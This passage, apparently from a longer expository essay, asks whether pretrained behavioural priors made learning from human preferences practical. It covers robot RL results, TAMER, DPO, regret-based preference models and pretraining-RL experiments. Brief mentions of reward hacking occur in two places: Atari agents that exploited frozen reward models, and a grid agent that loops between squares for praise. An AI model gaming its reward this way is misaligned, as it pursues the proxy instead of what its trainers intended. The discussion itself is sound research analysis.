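The snack packet is the most interesting case because the pretrained model failed all 60 attempts. Marking whole attempts as successes or failures would have given people no successes to approve, but corrections let them guide the robot through the part of the task it couldn't do. This worked because the model presumably handled other parts, such as reaching for the packet, well enough that people controlled only 17 per cent of the steps.

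These experiments compare ways of using a prior, so they are weaker evidence about training without one. Zhao and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL on some of the tasks and report that it was not competitive after the same amount of practice.

### One demonstration in place of a watching person

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results without a pretrained robot policy. Their system, AutoSERL, uses one recorded demonstration to decide when to intervene, so nobody has to stand by to correct the robot. It follows three rules:

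- If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the program moves it back towards a point further along.
- If the robot gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the program returns it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening and leaves it to learn by itself.

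The researchers compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL and with SERL, an earlier version of HIL-SERL without interventions. Both started with 20 demonstrations of each task. The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to succeed in all 50 test attempts, and how well SERL did after the same amount of time as AutoSERL.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 20 of 50 |
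| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0 of 50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0 of 50 |

SERL had 20 times as many demonstrations as AutoSERL but mostly failed, so guidance during practice mattered more than the number of demonstrations beforehand. Like a behavioural prior, AutoSERL's demonstration leads the robot to useful situations that random movement would rarely reach. The policy still starts from scratch, however, and it can outperform the demonstration. In the power-plug task, one policy trained with a clumsy 99-step demonstration learned to do the task in 54 steps.

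HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent on every task here in an average of about 40 minutes, but in *ConRFT* it averaged 31.9 per cent after 49 minutes, both times without a pretrained robot policy. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues started every attempt from the same position in these tests, while Chen and colleagues varied it. How much a prior seems to help thus depends heavily on how much variation the robot has to handle.

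AutoSERL removes the human corrections, but someone still has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers varied the starting position in only one task, by up to 3 centimetres in each direction. In every task, the robot brings one held object to one target along a path that a single recording can describe. Liu and colleagues say that their recovery rule cannot handle tasks that go wrong in many different ways, and they suggest using more data to learn how to recover.

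## Did pretrained priors make preference learning practical?

The argument that they did has four premises:

1. Human signals are scarce, and each one carries little information.
2. An agent that learns from scratch has to spend those signals on becoming competent as well as on finding out what people want.
3. A behavioural prior makes the agent competent before anyone gives feedback.
4. Feedback then only has to select among things the model can already do.

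If all four are true, they help explain why rankings for 33,000 prompts were enough to make GPT-3 follow instructions on a wide range of subjects, while Christiano and colleagues needed 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. But language-model developers changed several other things at the same time, so there are rival explanations.

### Is human judgement the scarce resource?

A person comparing clips supplies at most a few hundred bits an hour, so the first premise is right about how little information people provide. Whether this shortage matters depends on how much they have to convey. It hardly mattered for a single Atari game, since the labels for a run cost about as much as the computer time. The shortage becomes serious when one system has to learn thousands of behaviours.

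A stronger objection comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero learned stronger policies from self-play alone than its predecessor AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games. The rules of the game score every result automatically. If an agent can learn this well from nothing when reward is easy to get, perhaps earlier agents were held back by the difficulty of getting judgements and not by the lack of a prior.

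The untrained Minecraft agent shows that an agent can fail to learn even when its reward requires no human judgement. In self-play, an untrained agent faces an equally weak opponent, so one of them wins every game that isn't drawn. In Minecraft, an untrained agent never collects the first log, so it has no success to learn from. The effort of judging behaviour and the rarity of good behaviour are therefore separate obstacles.

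| | Untrained agent soon does something worth rewarding | Untrained agent almost never does |
|---|---|---|
| Free, automatic reward | AlphaZero learned from scratch | The Minecraft agent made almost no progress |
| Signals from people | Agents learned Bowling and the backflip | TAMER completed none of three long robot tasks |

A prior helps with the right-hand column, and cheaper judgements help with the bottom row. Open-ended writing has both problems, because random text is almost never worth preferring and no rule can determine which of two essays is better. Shen and colleagues also consider learning from experience alone impractical so far for language-model reasoning.

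### Replacing the trainer

Developers have also found ways to get judgements with less human work. In 2025 and 2026, much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models used *checked rewards*, where a program compares an answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable checks are difficult or impossible to specify for customer service, teaching and safety-critical decisions, so developers still need preferences there.

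A model can also supply the preferences by reading two answers and choosing the better one, and *Pref-GUIDE* cites similar work that uses pretrained models to label an agent's behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe another automatic method, which judges the steps of an unfinished solution. A program has the model complete the solution several times from a given point and records how often the final answer is right. If two of eight attempts succeed from one point and six of eight succeed after the next step, the estimated value rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The difference, 0.5, estimates that step's advantage under the model's current policy. COACH needs its trainer to supply this quantity, but here a program calculates it without any human time.

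These substitutes make a good prior more important. A model that judges answers is normally a pretrained model itself, so its judgements depend on what it learned from human writing. Labels for unfinished solutions carry no information if every attempt to complete them fails. Automated judgements therefore don't remove the need for coverage, and people still have to write the problems, the tests or the judging criteria.

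### Do agents pay for competence in signals?

The second premise fits TAMER and COACH well, because their agents learn only from the trainer's signals and so need some feedback for every improvement in skill. It fits reward models less well, because an agent with a reward model gains most of its skill through practice. An Atari agent, for example, learned what counted as good play from comparisons, and learned how to play that way over 50 million steps of practice.

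An incompetent agent still wastes feedback, though less directly. Ibarz and colleagues explain that when an agent explores badly, its clips are similar, so a trainer can't convey much by comparing them. Some of the 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game must have gone to the agent's early failures, but nobody has measured how many.

Language models can have the same problem when they start too far from the target. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model to describe business processes in a strict formal notation. One version imitated examples of the notation before reinforcement learning, and another skipped that step. The second version's score for correct syntax got stuck at 0.664, about 0.26 below the first. Its attempts were all similarly poor, so ranking them against one another produced only noise. It did learn to keep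 its descriptions simple, which it could do without mastering the notation.

The Llama model already had a broad behavioural prior and had learned to follow instructions. A broad prior therefore doesn't guarantee competence at a particular task.

### Does a prior supply the competence?

Researchers can test the third premise by varying the amount of pretraining while keeping the task and the feedback the same. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, mainly rewarding correct final answers.

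The copy trained on 4 billion tokens solved about 2 per cent of the test problems at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 per cent. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some runs failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did as well at the first attempt as the standard method of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. In general, copies that could solve more problems in several attempts before reinforcement learning could also solve more afterwards.

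The gains were weaker on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data increased these gains substantially. Making the model four times larger improved its scores before and after training, but hardly changed the gain from training. This fits the third premise closely, because how well the prior covered the task mattered most.

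Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. They pretrained models of many sizes to predict the moves in human games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles that gave no reward if any move was wrong. For any given amount of reinforcement learning, models that had predicted human moves better also solved more puzzles, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. Models with more pretraining data also improved faster.

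These experiments used automatic checks, so they test whether a prior helps a model learn from reward, not whether it helps people teach the model. All the copies that Bansal and colleagues compared had also had some pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing reinforcement learning without pretraining. In its multiplication experiments, models that switched to reinforcement learning too early did not benefit from it.

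One can object that pretraining only shifts human effort from giving feedback to writing the training text. At roughly three words for every four tokens, 4 billion tokens is about 3 billion words. Someone writing 1,000 words an hour would need 3 million hours to write that much, compared with the thousands of hours spent labelling summaries. If the writing counts as human effort, even a small language model uses far more of it than any TAMER agent did.

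The objection is correct about the total human effort, but "practical" usually refers to the additional effort of teaching something new. The people who wrote the pretraining text did so for their own reasons, and one prior can serve any number of later tasks. The chess models likewise drew on about 13 billion moves that people had already played on the website Lichess. Where no such record exists, someone has to create it, as OpenAI's contractors did by playing Minecraft. Even then, creating it can save labour overall, as the expert's demonstrations did in Qbert.

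### Does feedback only select?

The fourth premise is the weakest, though some results support it. In *What Broke & Why*, for example, reinforcement learning made a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

Bansal and colleagues found that this pattern depended on whether their model first imitated worked solutions. When it did, later reinforcement learning improved its first attempts but slightly reduced its success within 32 attempts. When they skipped the imitation, both measures rose substantially. They suspect that imitation had already shown the model how to solve the training problems, so reinforcement learning had less to discover. Some of the evidence that feedback only selects among behaviours the model already has may therefore reflect the imitation stage that usually comes first.

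Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On harder puzzles, it more often brought correct moves with an initial probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three.

How much a model can learn also depends on whether the feedback gives credit for partial success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tried to teach a small model a behaviour that it initially produced about 0.5 per cent of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed, but rewarding progress towards the target as well raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent.

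Rewarding only complete success can be too strict. One common training method draws a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the model succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time and the group has eight answers, about 96 per cent of groups contain no success. Every answer in such a group gets a reward of 0, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group.

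A teacher's help can break this deadlock. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave guidance on a few problems at the limit of the model's ability. Some attempts then succeeded, and reinforcement learning could strengthen what had worked. This training improved success within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard.

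A strict enough definition of a new ability can make the premise true, but only trivially. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the original model could never succeed, however many times it tried, and almost no written answer would meet that test.

It would be more accurate to say that feedback can build on behaviour the model produces rarely or in part. Human comparisons may suit this well because people can reward partial progress. But these experiments all used programmed rewards, and none compared human preferences with right-or-wrong checks on the same rare behaviour.

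### Could reward models explain the success?

Reward models greatly reduced the amount of human feedback needed in Atari games, even without a pretrained prior. The pretrained GPT-2 also needed a reward model when Ziegler and colleagues tuned its style, because spending ten seconds on each of its 2 million practice continuations would have taken a person more than 5,500 hours.

Researchers would need to train agents on one task with and without a prior, and with and without a reward model, to separate the two explanations. Ibarz and colleagues ran half of this experiment in Atari games with a simulated trainer. All their agents had reward models, but only some had demonstrations. The reward model alone was enough in only some games.

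For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) provides an example of a prior without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares them. Training can then adjust the policy directly until it predicts people's choices. Suppose β = 1, the prior gives two answers probabilities of 2 and 4 per cent, and the new policy gives both 3 per cent. The first answer is now 1.5 times as likely as it was under the prior, and the second is 0.75 times as likely. The ratio of 1.5 to 0.75 is 2, so the policy predicts that people will choose the first answer two times out of three.

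The widespread use of DPO shows that a separate reward model isn't essential once a pretrained prior exists. The prior's contribution is less clear, because in DPO the policy itself generalises from people's answers, as a reward model otherwise would. Nobody appears to have tested all four combinations (with or without a pretrained prior, and with or without a separate reward model) on one task with human trainers.

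### Could parallel labelling explain it?

People don't need a pretrained prior to compare behaviour in parallel. Many people can compare stored answers at the same time, and they could do the same with the Atari clips.

Stored labels may stay useful for longer when the policy starts from a good prior. The agents of Christiano and colleagues soon behaved in ways their early labels didn't cover, whereas a tuned language model stays close to the fluent text it started with. In Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit task, a model trained on early labels alone did worse than one trained with continuing feedback, but people still preferred it in more than a third of comparisons. The prior may therefore partly explain why labelling in advance works.

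A direct test would compare labels collected only early in training with labels collected throughout, for agents with and without a prior, on the same task. The two studies each cover half of this comparison, but their tasks are very different and the first used a simulated trainer. In Atari, stored labels weren't safe even with demonstrations, since new agents exploited frozen reward models in three games.

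### Could the one-turn format explain it?

A chatbot's answer usually counts as a single action, which avoids most of the credit assignment that makes games and robotics hard. Theorists often assume this. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* treats preference tuning as a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the model receives a prompt and chooses a response, and the choice has no effect on the next prompt.

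Bansal and colleagues kept the one-turn format and varied the pretraining, which separates the effect of the format from that of the prior. Some weakly pretrained copies failed even though every task was a single question, so the format isn't enough. The Minecraft experiment varied the prior on a long task, with games of 12,000 steps. The prior mattered in both experiments, though neither used human feedback.

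The short format probably still helps. After reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues' chess models found better candidate moves but remained weak on lines of play longer than five moves.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

The one-turn format may suit human feedback for another reason. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that people compare the total reward in two clips. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people are more likely to compare *regret*, how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

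For a single step, regret is the negative of the *optimal advantage*,

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

where the stars refer to the best policy. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. COACH instead compares an action with the agent's current policy, so its advantages change as the agent learns.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts a 98 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the regret model also described real human preferences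 better than the usual one.

If people judge by regret but a developer fits the usual model, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, and the developer treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this is harmless if the network learns the optimal advantage exactly. The best action in every state then scores 0 and no action scores higher, so an agent behaves optimally whether it maximizes the immediate score or looks further ahead.

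In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the optimal advantage of going right is 0 in every square. Going left scores −0.81 in A, −1.71 in B and −1.9 in C, so the agent can reach G without planning.

However, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose the network adds 2, so that going right scores 2 and going left from C scores 0.1. A myopic agent still goes right. An agent with γ = 0.9 can get 10 by pacing between C and B forever but only 2 by stepping into G, so it falls into a praise loop even though the trainer was never too generous.

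Knox and colleagues tested this prediction with simulated preferences in 1,080 runs on very small grids. The myopic and far-sighted agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total reward correctly predicted which agent would do better. Extending the training clips past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

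Language-model developers mostly avoid the problem because their training maximises the score of one response and ignores later turns, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained choice for a chatbot, whose answers affect the rest of a conversation. The choice makes sense if the scores are optimal advantages, because a person who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer has already taken the later turns into account.

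*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains that TAMER relies on the same idea. The 2023 paper does not discuss TAMER, but under its interpretation, language-model tuning returns to TAMER's myopia, using comparisons instead of key presses.

TAMER could predict the trainer's signal for every available action and choose the action with the highest prediction. A language model can't do this for every possible response, so a pretrained prior helps by concentrating the search on plausible ones. The prior makes good responses easier to find, while the trainer's foresight makes them easier to recognise.

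How developers interpret feedback still matters after pretraining. Kim and colleagues built a tuning method on regret, which also accounts for the policy that produced each response. They report consistent gains on tests of mathematical reasoning and human preference. A more direct test of Knox and colleagues' 2023 argument would be to collect human comparisons over whole conversations, fit both kinds of model to them, and train far-sighted chatbots on the results. Knox and colleagues tested the argument only in grid worlds.

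### Could compute and money explain it?

Language-model projects also had far larger budgets for computing and labelling than the TAMER project. But more practice didn't help the non-pretrained Minecraft agent, which played as many games as the pretrained ones.

Compute is hard to separate from the prior as an explanation because developers use most of it to build the prior. Shen and colleagues divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5 per cent at small budgets and 32 per cent at large ones. At small budgets, the extra compute gained by starting reinforcement learning early didn't make up for the weaker prior. Nobody has run the same test with human feedback.

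The effect of a larger labelling budget is less certain. At 750 comparisons an hour, people could make 1.5 million comparisons in 2,000 hours, about 220 times as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for any game. No published experiment appears to have given an agent without a prior close to that many. The comparisons would probably be wasted on random text, but in Montezuma's Revenge people might be able to reward small signs of progress that the game's score ignores.

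### What a prior costs

Behaviour that the prior does not cover stays hard to teach, and the developer has to do extra work to supply examples, hints or more detailed rewards. Qu suggests treating an intermediate stage of training as preparation that brings the model to a point where reinforcement learning can work. For the Llama model, this meant imitating examples of the notation first.

Preparing a model by imitation can damage its other abilities. When Bansal and colleagues trained their model to imitate mathematical solutions, its scores on six general tests fell by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the imitation left those scores almost unchanged.

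A model also inherits faults from its prior, and feedback can strengthen them. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that training sometimes made a wrong move more likely because the model had preferred it from the start, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Ibarz and colleagues attribute lower scores in Breakout to their expert's demonstrations, in which the expert never used the very effective tactic of sending the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall.

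Human feedback won't necessarily correct a fault inherited from pretraining. If every answer a model offers contains the same mistake, comparing two of them can't reveal it. The trainer would have to write a better answer, correct the mistake directly, or wait for the model to produce a response without it.

### Where learning from scratch still has a case

Some behaviours have no human record to learn from. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's, whose behaviour people can judge but can't easily control. Their one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from comparisons alone, and could not have learned it from any collection of human movements.

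Learning from scratch can also be better when people perform a task badly or in only one way, as it was for AlphaZero and for the agents in Enduro. It requires either a reward that is easy to compute or a person who can recognise play better than their own.

A pretrained prior may not be worth the effort for small tasks with few actions. A Deep TAMER agent learned Bowling in 15 minutes on an ordinary laptop, although it needed an encoder. Researchers still work on such cases, and the agents in *Pref-GUIDE* began with five or ten minutes of live feedback from one person on each task, along with a task reward. Someone could spend that long teaching a device a habit of their own, provided that it soon does something they can recognise as progress.
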